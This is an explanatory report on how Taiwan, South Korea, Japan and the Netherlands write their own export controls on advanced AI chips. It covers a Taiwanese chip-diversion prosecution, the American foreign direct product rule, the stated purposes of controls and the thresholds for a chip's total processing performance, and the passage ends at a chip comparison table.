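# How a middle-sized technology economy builds its own export controls on advanced computing

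## What export controls are and why a middle-sized economy needs its own

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence, which covers either one transaction or a class of them. The United States has had such rules in peacetime since the 1940s, and most industrial countries have some version of them, usually to limit the spread of weapons. Since 2022 the rules have also covered advanced computing items (the high-performance chips that train and run AI, and the servers and computers that contain them) and the machines that make such chips. The United States wrote the broadest of the new rules, but Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make much of what they cover, and each government has had to decide how much to rely on American law and how much of its own to write.

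Most of the goods in question are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Allen and Goldston (2025) give an early example from computing in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors, which also run ordinary company servers, to four Chinese organisations working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The machine was used for research related to nuclear weapons, which a customs officer could not have learned by inspecting the chips.

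Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, borrows a distinction from J. Fred Bucy, who was president of Texas Instruments in the 1970s. Bucy distinguished technology, which is the know-how for designing and manufacturing a product, from the product itself. A government that stopped chipmaking machines at the port but let the drawings be emailed abroad would control little of the technology.

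Under a licence requirement, officials may approve an export application, refuse it or attach conditions, so the requirement works as a ban only if they refuse every application. American officials generally handle applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason for approval. In 2023 Japan announced a licence requirement for 23 types of chipmaking machine without any such presumption, according to Reuters reporting that Allen and Goldston cite. Two countries can therefore control the same item but allow very different quantities of it to be exported.

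### One server order

Export control systems differ a good deal in detail, but they all ask what the exporter is sending, to whom, for what use and to which country. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime*, define the subject along these lines and add a purpose, which is national security or foreign policy. (Wolf oversaw US dual-use controls from 2010 to 2017.)

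A Taiwanese criminal case shows how the questions apply to a real order. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the server maker Super Micro, over AI servers that ended up in China. The facts below are the prosecutors' allegations, as reported in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

The item was a server with Nvidia B300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. Officials determine whether an item needs a licence by checking a technology list, which describes goods by technical parameters. Taiwan takes its dual-use list from the European Union, and The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) says that Europe's list does not cover this trade. If that is right, US rules control a server with these specifications, but Taiwan's probably do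 not.

Governments also control exports by buyer, using entity lists that name companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a licence. The obvious way to evade such a list is to use an unknown buyer. Some of the accused allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some allegedly built fake websites and falsified information.

An exporter can need a licence even to send an unlisted item to an unlisted buyer, because of what the buyer will do with it. This is an end-use control. The most common kind is the catch-all control, which covers any unlisted good that the exporter knows, or has been told by the government, may serve a prohibited use. Taiwan has had one since 2004, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs controls on dual-use goods. Allen and Goldston describe Taiwan's catch-all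 as limited to the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Such a control would not normally cover training a commercial AI model.

The last thing to check is the destination. Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. This is diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. Its purpose is to avoid suspicion, and an export form that lists Indonesia as the destination attracts little. The other 16 servers are a harder problem for Taiwan's rules, because they went straight to China. Taiwan lists China as a restricted region, but only for 12 categories of equipment for making semiconductor wafers, which do not include finished AI servers.

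The companies did most of the checking. Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that Nvidia and Super Micro strictly controlled the servers' sales, end users and end uses, and that buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and supply documentation. AP adds that an order for more than eight servers required a visit to the customer's site. These precautions were sensible, but the prosecutors' "key figure" is the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, whose job included authorising the release of the chips. The scheme failed in part, as a further 56 servers never left Taiwan.

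### Slow regimes and fast American rules

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country, so during the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through an informal committee called CoCom, which targeted the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. They dissolved it in 1994. Governments now coordinate through four multilateral regimes, whose members agree on common control lists and then put them into national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, including chips and chipmaking machines.

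Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can block a change. Members usually get one opportunity a year to add items, and Allen and Goldston say adding one can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. Conditions have not been favourable, since Russia belongs to Wassenaar and to two of the other three regimes. Wolf and Weinstein cite the December 2022 meeting, where significant proposals from allied countries failed to win consensus. The European Commission has also complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

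Russia is only part of the problem. Wassenaar's founding document rules out controls directed "against any state or group of states", and its members meant it to prevent the spread of weapons. A control on AI chips for China as a whole would therefore fit badly even if Russia were not a member. Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes but follows their lists through the EU's version, which it adopted in 2009, so it is subject to their delays without having a vote.

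The United States acted outside the regimes. In October 2022 BIS introduced licence requirements for high-end AI chips going to anyone in China, for machines that make advanced chips, and for help that Americans give to advanced chip production there. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which the link between chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later BIS extended the controls to these chips by using total processing performance and performance density (roughly, performance for a chip's size) as measures. Nvidia then introduced the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and added 140 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the second Trump administration rescinded within months. The same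 administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and approved sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records. A proposal made to Wassenaar in October 2022 might still have been awaiting agreement in August 2025.

American export controls matter to Taipei and Seoul partly because they reach beyond the American border. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies them to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A good falls under the rule if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if the factory made it on equipment that is itself such a product. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, a chip can come under US law without ever entering the United States. BIS extended the rule in 2020 to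 chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had made Huawei's AI chips, halted that business the same year. In December 2024 BIS also applied the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin chip, where "US-origin" includes chips made with American machines. Allen and Goldston conclude that this covers effectively all chips in the world, although a country that adopts equivalent controls may obtain an exemption.

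### Why American law is not enough

A government in Taipei or Seoul has a respectable argument for doing nothing. Its large firms already follow American export rules because they cannot work without American tools. A national law would add a second set of forms. It would also give China reason to blame the government itself instead of Washington, and so invite retaliation. When the Netherlands was moving closer to the American position in 2022, the Chinese ambassador there warned that China "won't just swallow this".

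The FDPR gives powers only to American officials. Exporters apply to BIS for a licence, and a Taiwanese trade official cannot grant or refuse one, or investigate an exporter for failing to get one. A Taiwanese prosecutor cannot charge anyone with breaking the rule. In the Keelung case, the charges were instead breach of trust and forgery. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster on a parliamentary hearing of 2 November 2026, explains that the restrictions on China leave out integrated circuits and key wafer materials, and that Taiwanese law has no matching criminal penalty.

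Prosecutors have asked for the maximum of five years for four of the defendants, but the offences, forgery and breach of trust, concern lies and betrayed employers rather than the export itself. If the seller had known and accepted that the servers were going to China, and had written "China" on every form, the same export would have reached the same buyer with no false document and no deceived company. It is hard to see what the prosecutors could have charged. Singapore has faced the same problem. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* describes a case over servers worth more than US$390 million, which prosecutors there brought as fraud.

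American enforcement from abroad has not filled the gap. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, yet in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. Reporting that month traced them to Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them on. The FDPR was in force throughout. BIS's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for the work has stayed about flat after inflation. In 2024 its head told Congress that staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. BIS relies heavily on companies, including those in Taiwan, to police themselves.

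A government that relies wholly on the FDPR also leaves policy decisions to Washington. In 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for H20 sales in April, then approved sales in August. Both decisions may have been right, but a government without its own law could not have acted on a different view or kept a control in place after the Americans dropped theirs.

*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to bring local regulations into line with the FDPR under the trade agreement that Taiwan signed with the United States in February 2026. The stated aim is to keep the island from becoming a loophole for transshipment. It is unclear how much independent judgement this alignment would leave Taiwan, but it would at least give Taiwanese officials rules of their own to enforce.

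### Middle-sized technology economies and their laws

A "middle-sized technology economy" holds an important part of the supply chain but cannot set the rules alone. The term has little to do with national income. Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips and has about half of the world's capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Japan is a larger economy than the other three, but it is a useful comparison because it also has a strong position, in chipmaking equipment, that depends on what others do.

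Even with a monopoly like ASML's, a country may find it hard to dictate terms, as Japan's experience in 2019 suggests. In July of that year, the Japanese government began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, which chipmakers need. Japanese firms responded by moving production of the chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the FDPR, so its control ended at its own border. The United States can apply its controls abroad because so many factories depend on American tools. A smaller producer has less leverage, and for most purposes it needs partners whose controls resemble its own.

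Each of the four has a statute to build on. Taiwan's is Article 13 of its 1993 Foreign Trade Act, which governs what Taiwanese law calls strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). Article 19 of South Korea's 1987 Foreign Trade Act tied the control list to the multilateral regimes until an August 2024 amendment allowed for equivalent cooperation among other groups of countries. Japan's 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for controlled technology under Article 25 and for controlled goods under Article 48. The Netherlands applies EU Regulation 2021/821 through its 2008 Strategic Goods Decree. In June 2023 it used Article 9 of the regulation, which lets member states add items for reasons of public security or human rights, to require licences for advanced chipmaking machines.

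### Authority, capacity and will

A country with such a statute may still lack working controls. An effective system needs three things at once, which Allen and Goldston call authority, capacity and will. Authority is the government's legal power to list an item on its own initiative, restrict a named buyer or control goods made abroad. Capacity is the money, people and technology needed to process licences and catch violations. Will is the readiness to use both for a particular end, such as keeping advanced chips from China.

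Specialists have disagreed about whether allied governments lack the legal authority to control technology that the multilateral regimes have not listed, or the will to use that authority. Wolf and Weinstein argued in 2023 that, with rare exceptions, allied governments' laws let them control little beyond what the regimes had listed, and Casey took much the same view that year. Allen and Goldston found in 2025 that the allies lacked several American tools, above all a foreign direct product rule (FDPR), but generally could control chips and chipmaking machines outside the regimes if they chose to. The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 are good evidence for the later view, since both governments acted under laws they already had.

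Legal authority and political will are harder to separate than the scheme implies, however. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine they had used existing powers to impose restrictions they previously thought would need new legislation. The laws had not changed, so how a ministry's lawyers interpret an old statute seems to depend somewhat on what the minister wants to do.

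South Korea is the clearer example of a country that lacks the political will. Its legislature loosened the link between its export controls and the multilateral regimes in August 2024, but by March 2025 the government had still not joined the Dutch and the Japanese in controlling advanced chip technology outside those regimes. About 60 per cent of South Korean chip exports, worth some $66 billion, went to Chinese customers in 2022, which probably explains a good part of the hesitation. Figures on capacity are limited, but the United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office the following year. Few people who have worked with BIS think that it has enough.

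Taiwan fits the optimistic finding about authority least well. The country comparison in Allen and Goldston covers which kinds of licence requirement a government can impose. But the Keelung prosecutors lacked a criminal offence to go with such a requirement, and a ministry cannot make up for that by interpreting its powers broadly.

Allen and Goldston's findings on individual countries describe the position in March 2025, and some are now out of date. They wrote that no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and semiconductor firms, but Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its entity list later that year. In June 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs updated the list again, and TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government was considering controls on AI chips above a threshold of computing power. Less encouragingly,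 when legislators met for their hearing in November 2026, the 12 categories of wafer equipment that Allen and Goldston had found on the restricted list for China were still the only ones there.

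## Policy objectives: what the controls are meant to achieve

The AI chip control that Taiwan's government was considering in 2026 would need a threshold of computing power, and officials cannot choose one sensibly until they know what the control is for. If they want to keep chips away from Chinese weapons laboratories, the buyer matters more than the threshold, since ordinary server processors can handle much of the laboratories' work. The threshold matters a great deal if the aim is to slow China's AI industry, and officials would have to change it as chips improve.

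Governments have used controls like these to pursue at least seven objectives, often several at once. Each objective would lead to different rules if pursued alone.

| Objective | What goes on the list | Destinations | Licensing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing weapons proliferation | Goods with an identifiable link to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes | All, with easier terms for trusted partners | Case by case |
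| Denying a foreign military | Anything that improves its weapons, including some commercial chips | The country concerned and likely intermediaries | Denial for military buyers, review for civilian ones |
| Slowing a rival's AI or chip industry | The best chips, and the machines and parts for making them | The whole country, and its companies abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Protecting domestic know-how | Designs and manufacturing processes more than finished goods | Anywhere with a competitor, including friendly countries | Case by case |
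| Avoiding use as a transit point | Whatever the countries of origin control | Trading hubs and unfamiliar buyers | Approval once the exporter proves who the final buyer is |
| Meeting a partner's demands | The partner's list | The partner's choice | As close to the partner's as the law allows |
| Gaining diplomatic leverage | Goods the other country needs and cannot easily replace | One country | Denial or delay until it makes a concession |

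Most allied governments wrote their export control laws with weapons proliferation in mind. According to Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, CoCom had also tried to contain the Soviet Union, but the regimes that followed it narrowed the focus to weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and the goods that go into them. Wolf adds that civilian goods and buyers were easier to tell from military ones in the 1990s than they are now.

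A government that only wants to deny chips to a foreign military may need the same controls on the whole country as one that wants to hold back the country's industry. For years the United States tried to keep its best chips from the Chinese military while selling them to Chinese companies. Direct sales to the military stopped, but shell companies kept buying for it, as Allen and Goldston recount, and in October 2022 Washington extended the controls to all of China. The two objectives would still lead to different licensing decisions. A government concerned only with the military could license chips for a Chinese hospital if it trusted the hospital's paperwork, while one trying to hold back the industry would want to know how much computing power China was getting in total.

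American officials have been fairly open about the broader aim. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." An internal Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 gave a narrower reason for restricting chipmaking technology, namely that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also recorded an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so the Dutch had to consider a partner's demand too.

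A partner's demand is a poor objective for an export control law. Officials would have no basis for deciding cases the partner has not considered, and they would have to change the rules whenever the partner changed its own. Wolf, who wants much closer coordination among allies, argues that they will adopt new kinds of control only if they believe their own security requires it, and that none will do so merely to help American industry.

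South Korea protects industrial know-how under a separate statute, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. A company needs the trade ministry's approval to export any of 76 listed technologies. According to the US Semiconductor Industry Association, Seoul has often used the act to stop transfers to China that would have hurt Korean companies' competitiveness, even where it saw no direct link to weapons. This separation is useful because Seoul can stop a manufacturing process from going abroad for commercial reasons without having to describe the sale as a threat to peace.

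### The case for writing the objective down

Export control statutes let ministers restrict trade only for certain purposes. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which the Dutch used in 2023, requires a control to be justified by "public security", which includes preventing terrorism, or by human rights. Article 48 of Japan's trade act allows a control outside the multilateral regimes when an export "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", in Allen and Goldston's wording. Neither passage mentions a rival's industrial progress. A Dutch minister who wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking would have to explain why this served public security, and one who only wanted to protect ASML's market share could not use Article 9.

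Japanese law does allow export controls on economic grounds, but in a separate paragraph from those on security grounds. The *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, gives "world peace and international security" as the ground in Article 48(1). Article 48(3) lets the minister require approval to balance international payments or for the "sound development" of trade and the national economy. Exporting without permission carries up to five years in prison when the control rests on the economic ground, up to seven when it rests on the security ground, and up to ten for goods closely tied to weapons of mass destruction.

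These stated purposes limit governments, but less than they appear to, because governments can interpret them broadly. BIS justified its 2022 limits on American help for Chinese chip factories by reasoning that such help could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. None of the allies that Allen and Goldston surveyed takes that view of chipmaking.

Officials also need a test for judging applications. Article 15 of the EU regulation, as reproduced in Respectus' *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), requires them to consider international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion, but these factors do not settle how to decide. Suppose that a commercial cloud company in China orders a thousand advanced AI chips, with honest papers and no military customers. An official whose job is to prevent weapons proliferation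 should approve the sale, but one whose job is to slow China's AI industry should refuse it.

Exporters and partner governments have to predict these decisions. A machine maker whose application is refused has to guess whether older models will be refused too, unless it knows the reason. Before approving an export, an EU licensing authority must check whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical transaction". If one has, the authority must consult that state, which has ten working days to say whether it considers the two transactions the same. Member states must also review each refusal every three years and, at the third review, explain why they are keeping it, which is hard to do if nobody recorded its purpose. Decisions are even harder to predict when a government mixes its aims. Washington's treatment of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, which ended with the US government taking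 a share of the proceeds, is difficult to explain by any single security objective.

A published policy statement also makes the controls more predictable to smugglers. This is probably a small drawback, because a government can publish its aim without revealing what makes its inspectors suspicious.

A government cannot tell whether a control has worked unless it knows what the control was supposed to do. Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites an official figure showing that American exports to Russia in the restricted categories fell by 95.9 per cent between 24 February and 1 July 2022, compared with the same period a year earlier. That is an excellent result if the aim was to end American supplies. If the aim was to weaken the Russian army, the government would also need to know what the army was getting from elsewhere. The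 White House's statement that two large tank plants had halted work for lack of foreign components is better evidence of whether the controls weakened the army, although the White House has an interest in showing that they did.

Judging chip controls also depends on what they were meant to achieve. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, which American rules did not restrict until October 2023. That counts against the 2022 thresholds if the aim was to stop China catching up in AI, but it is little evidence of whether they kept chips out of nuclear weapons research. Wolf told the commission that BIS lacks the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. Congress did not help in 2018, when it told the executive to control technologies "essential to national security" without defining the term.

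Weinstein concludes from the Russian case that controls are more likely to succeed when they have a clear purpose and allied support. That seems right, but Russia's invasion produced both, so the case cannot show how much the clear purpose contributed.

These arguments make a stronger case for having a precise objective than for publishing one. A broad phrase like "public security" satisfies the statute. Licensing officers and anyone who evaluates the results need a narrower aim, such as keeping exported chips from the Chinese military, but a ministry can put that in internal guidance. It can also explain the aim to a partner government in private, so only the need for predictability is a reason to publish it.

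### What the WTO allows

World Trade Organization rules also affect how a government describes the purpose of its controls. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members may not normally use licences to restrict exports, and any restrictions they do impose must treat other members alike. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The exception covers nuclear materials, arms and other goods supplied to a military, and measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations".

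In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit, a WTO panel ruled that the phrase "it considers" does not make each government the sole judge of its own security claims. It held that a panel may check whether an emergency exists, and that political or economic differences alone do not amount to one. Under the ruling, a government must also explain its security interests well enough to show good faith, and the explanation must be more specific the further the situation is from armed conflict. The United States has never accepted that panels may review such claims. Because the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing.

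Even so, the exception favours some objectives over others. A government can defend a control on chips for a foreign military fairly easily, since the text mentions military supply. To defend a control meant to slow a commercial industry, it must also show how the industry's products reach the armed forces. Diplomatic leverage and protection of domestic companies fit the exception worst. A rule that covers every destination is also harder to challenge, unless the complainant can show that officials refuse applications for one country and approve them for the rest.

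### Country-neutral rules and China's response

Naming a target may invite retaliation. A government that says it wants to slow China's chip industry gives Beijing a grievance and an official statement to cite as evidence. Fear of China's response is one reason South Korea has moved slowly.

The Dutch and Japanese governments answered this objection by not naming a target country when they announced their controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023. "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures," Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called her country's policy "country-neutral" and said that officials would judge each application on the product, its use, the end user and the destination. Under rules like these, exporters need a licence for every country, and officials distinguish between countries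 when they decide whether to grant one.

European export controls commonly avoid naming target countries, and exemptions for allies are also common. German officials told CSIS that their controls apply in principle to all countries and that singling one out requires sanctions. They also said that EU members and other allies are effectively exempt from the controls on items Germany has listed on its own. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains that the EU also issues general authorisations covering certain exports to Japan, the United States and a handful of other partners. Officials in Beijing would have had little trouble seeing that the new rules were aimed at China.

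Neutral wording did not hide that the controls were aimed at China. When the Dutch government extended its controls in January 2025, again without mentioning China, Chinese officials protested loudly. Japan proposed additions to its own controls the same month, and China's commerce ministry responded that "certain countries" had abused export controls to suppress the Chinese semiconductor industry. The ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

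The wording may still have softened China's response. Allen and Goldston describe China's reactions to the Dutch and Japanese rules up to early 2025, and all of them are warnings and protests. China treated the United States more harshly in December 2024, when it banned exports of certain critical minerals to the country, opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia and blacklisted large American defence companies. But American controls were also much broader, and China had reasons to be lenient with smaller suppliers however their regulations were worded. Weinstein cites a 2021 study by Paul Triolo, who found that Beijing was telling Chinese companies to phase out American chips but not Japanese, South Korean, European or Taiwanese ones. China needs those other suppliers more if it is trying to manage without American ones. It is therefore hard to say how much of China's restraint, if any,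 was due to the wording.

Neutrality also makes a policy harder for outsiders, including partner governments, to check. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial, and about half of its chipmaking equipment sales still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. Much of that equipment may have been outside the controls, so the figure does not prove that officials were approving everything. But a neutral rule with case-by-case review gives outsiders little basis for judging whether they were.

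Taiwan has less to gain from this approach, since it already names China as a restricted region for wafer equipment and has put Huawei on its entity list. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan Needs a New Sanctions Strategy* dismisses the worry about antagonising countries under sanctions because they are working against Taiwan anyway, but a hostile government can usually do more than it is already doing. Still, the wording of a trade regulation probably will not much change how Beijing sees Taipei.

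### Japan and South Korea, 2019 to 2023

A stated objective is of little use if the other country does not believe it. In July 2019, when Japan began to require individual licences for chip chemicals going to South Korea, it also removed the country from its "white list" of trusted trade partners. The Japanese government cited a breakdown of trust and lapses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. South Korea saw the measures as retaliation for its Supreme Court's rulings the previous autumn that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan denied any connection, but it gave no public evidence of the lapses that outsiders could assess, and retaliation for the rulings was a simpler explanation.

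The measure served neither of its possible purposes well, because Japanese companies moved production to South Korea. If Tokyo feared that the chemicals would leak from South Korea to weapons programmes, more of them were now being made there, beyond the reach of Japanese licensing officers. If it wanted to put pressure on Seoul, the move eased that pressure by giving South Korea a domestic source of the chemicals it was afraid of losing.

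Seoul responded by moving Japan from its own list of preferred destinations into a category that contained no other country, and by complaining to the WTO. The dispute ended in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th* reports that Japan lifted its restrictions immediately after a summit of the two countries' leaders in March, and that South Korea withdrew its complaint. A month later South Korea restored Japan's preferred status, which cut the time for reviewing a licence application from 15 days to five and the types of document needed for an individual licence from five to three.

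Because of the withdrawal, no WTO panel ruled on Japan's security claim. The timing makes a diplomatic purpose seem more likely than a technical one. Japanese officials may have concluded by then that South Korea's controls were sound, but they would have had to do so just as the two leaders were meeting.

### Taiwan and South Africa, September 2025

Taiwan's dispute with South Africa was over the location and status of Taiwan's representative office there. South Africa, which has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, began pressing Taipei in 2024 to move the office from Pretoria to Johannesburg. In July 2025 South Africa renamed the office and downgraded its status, which Taipei attributed to Chinese pressure. At the end of that month, Taiwan's foreign ministry said it might restrict chip exports in response.

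On 23 September Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including integrated circuits and memory, would need prior approval from late November. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) describes this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China. The ministry justified the controls on security grounds, saying in a notice quoted by Focus Taiwan that South Africa's actions had "posed dangers to the protection of national security and public safety".

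Two days later the government suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry had posted the notice only on its own website and not in the Cabinet's online gazette, where it would have had to appear for two months before taking effect. The controls were therefore never in force, and the ministry could withdraw them by removing the notice from its website.

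South Africa had not answered Taiwan's earlier calls for talks, but it agreed to them within two days of the announcement. It had not restored the office's name or status, however. Vaswani (2025), in *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often*, calls the move necessary and argues that Taiwan has only a short time to turn its technological lead into diplomatic influence. Exports of the listed goods were worth only about US$4 million the year before, according to an earlier report in the Taipei Times (2025). If the threat had any force, it came from the publicity or from fear of what Taiwan might do next. An expert interviewed for TaiwanPlus' *Taipei Restricts Chip Exports to South Africa as Diplomatic Row Deepens* warned that South African buyers might switch to mainland Chinese suppliers and not come back.

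The security ground fits the case poorly. A licensing officer reviewing an application to ship memory chips to a South African electronics company would have had to decide based on the latest news from Pretoria, because the buyer's identity and the chips' intended use would have been irrelevant. At the WTO, Taiwan would have had to argue that downgrading an office created an emergency in international relations, although the 2019 panel had said that political differences alone do not amount to one. Leverage is easy to evaluate, however, since the other government either makes the concession or does not.

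South Africa's request for talks may not have been the only reason for the retreat. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) says the government was reportedly also concerned that political intervention in the chip market could undermine confidence in TSMC. That worry would be reasonable, because TSMC's customers place orders on the assumption that unrelated disputes will not delay delivery, and China's foreign ministry had already accused Taipei of deliberately destabilising global supply chains. If Taiwan later restricts AI chips to China on grounds of national security, other governments may also find that reason less credible because Taiwan gave much the same one in a dispute over an office in Pretoria.

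The Global Taiwan Institute article treats the episode as evidence of what chip controls can do, and recommends that Taiwan use them more widely. It acknowledges that this would probably require a new law, because the SHTC system is for goods and buyers connected with weapons and military activity. It cites Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2018 as a model, which allows sanctions for foreign policy objectives as well as for national security and human rights. The opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer economic ties with China, controls Taiwan's legislature and might well block such a bill. But a separate sanctions law would let a Taiwanese government pressure another country openly, without requiring its export control officials to call a diplomatic dispute a security threat.

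## Technology lists: deciding which chips and machines need a licence

An exporter can check whether a product needs a licence by comparing its data sheet with the descriptions in a published technology list. The exporter does not have to investigate the buyer first, and a customs officer or a court can repeat the comparison later. This makes a list easier to enforce than a rule about how a buyer intends to use a chip, but a list only works for products that officials have thought to describe. Taiwan's list probably did not cover the AI servers in the Keelung case, and in 2026 the government began planning to add them.

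### The parts of a list entry

The American entry for AI chips has the code 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components, while other letters mark production machinery (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The EU and Taiwan, which copies the EU's list, use the same scheme, so an exporter in any of the three knows roughly where to look.

After the code, the entry describes the item, in this case an integrated circuit, and gives a technical parameter with a threshold. An entry for "AI chips" without a parameter would be close to useless, since a high-end phone also has a processor for running AI. Exporters must be able to work out the parameter's value and officials must be able to check it, preferably without testing the chip.

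In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 to extend the licence requirement from China and Macau to several groups of countries that the American government considers risky, leaving out its closer partners. Officials would normally refuse applications for China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. They would normally approve applications for the remaining countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed place. An exporter could therefore send a chip to Germany without a licence, and would probably get a licence for Vietnam but not for China.

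The same rule created an exemption called Notified Advanced Computing. It lets companies export some of the less powerful listed chips, and some that are not meant for data centres, if they tell BIS first and BIS does not object.

Officials must also consider products that contain a listed chip. The American list has an entry for servers with such chips, 4A090, but a server may also fall under other entries, for example because it encrypts data. In 2022 BIS tried to cover these cases with a general phrase, which applied to any other listed item that met the same performance levels. A year later it replaced the phrase with specific paragraphs in nine entries. That made the list longer, but exporters no longer had to search all of it for products that might qualify.

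### Total processing performance and the H20

The October 2023 rule scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in training or running a neural network. Chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the factor of 2 converts MacTOPS into the figure they advertise. An exporter can therefore multiply the advertised figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip is working on.

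Nvidia's A100, for example, does 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia advertises as 312 trillion operations. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, so the score is the same. The rule uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, so a company can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a convenient precision. The rule also leaves out speed gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that can double the advertised speed.

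The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die (the piece of silicon with the circuits on it) in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP threshold, and the buyer could combine them.

A chip falls into the upper tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The lower tier covers data-centre chips that miss those marks but still have either a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's published figures for the A100 and H100, and the figures widely reported for the H20, give these results:

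| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Position under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |

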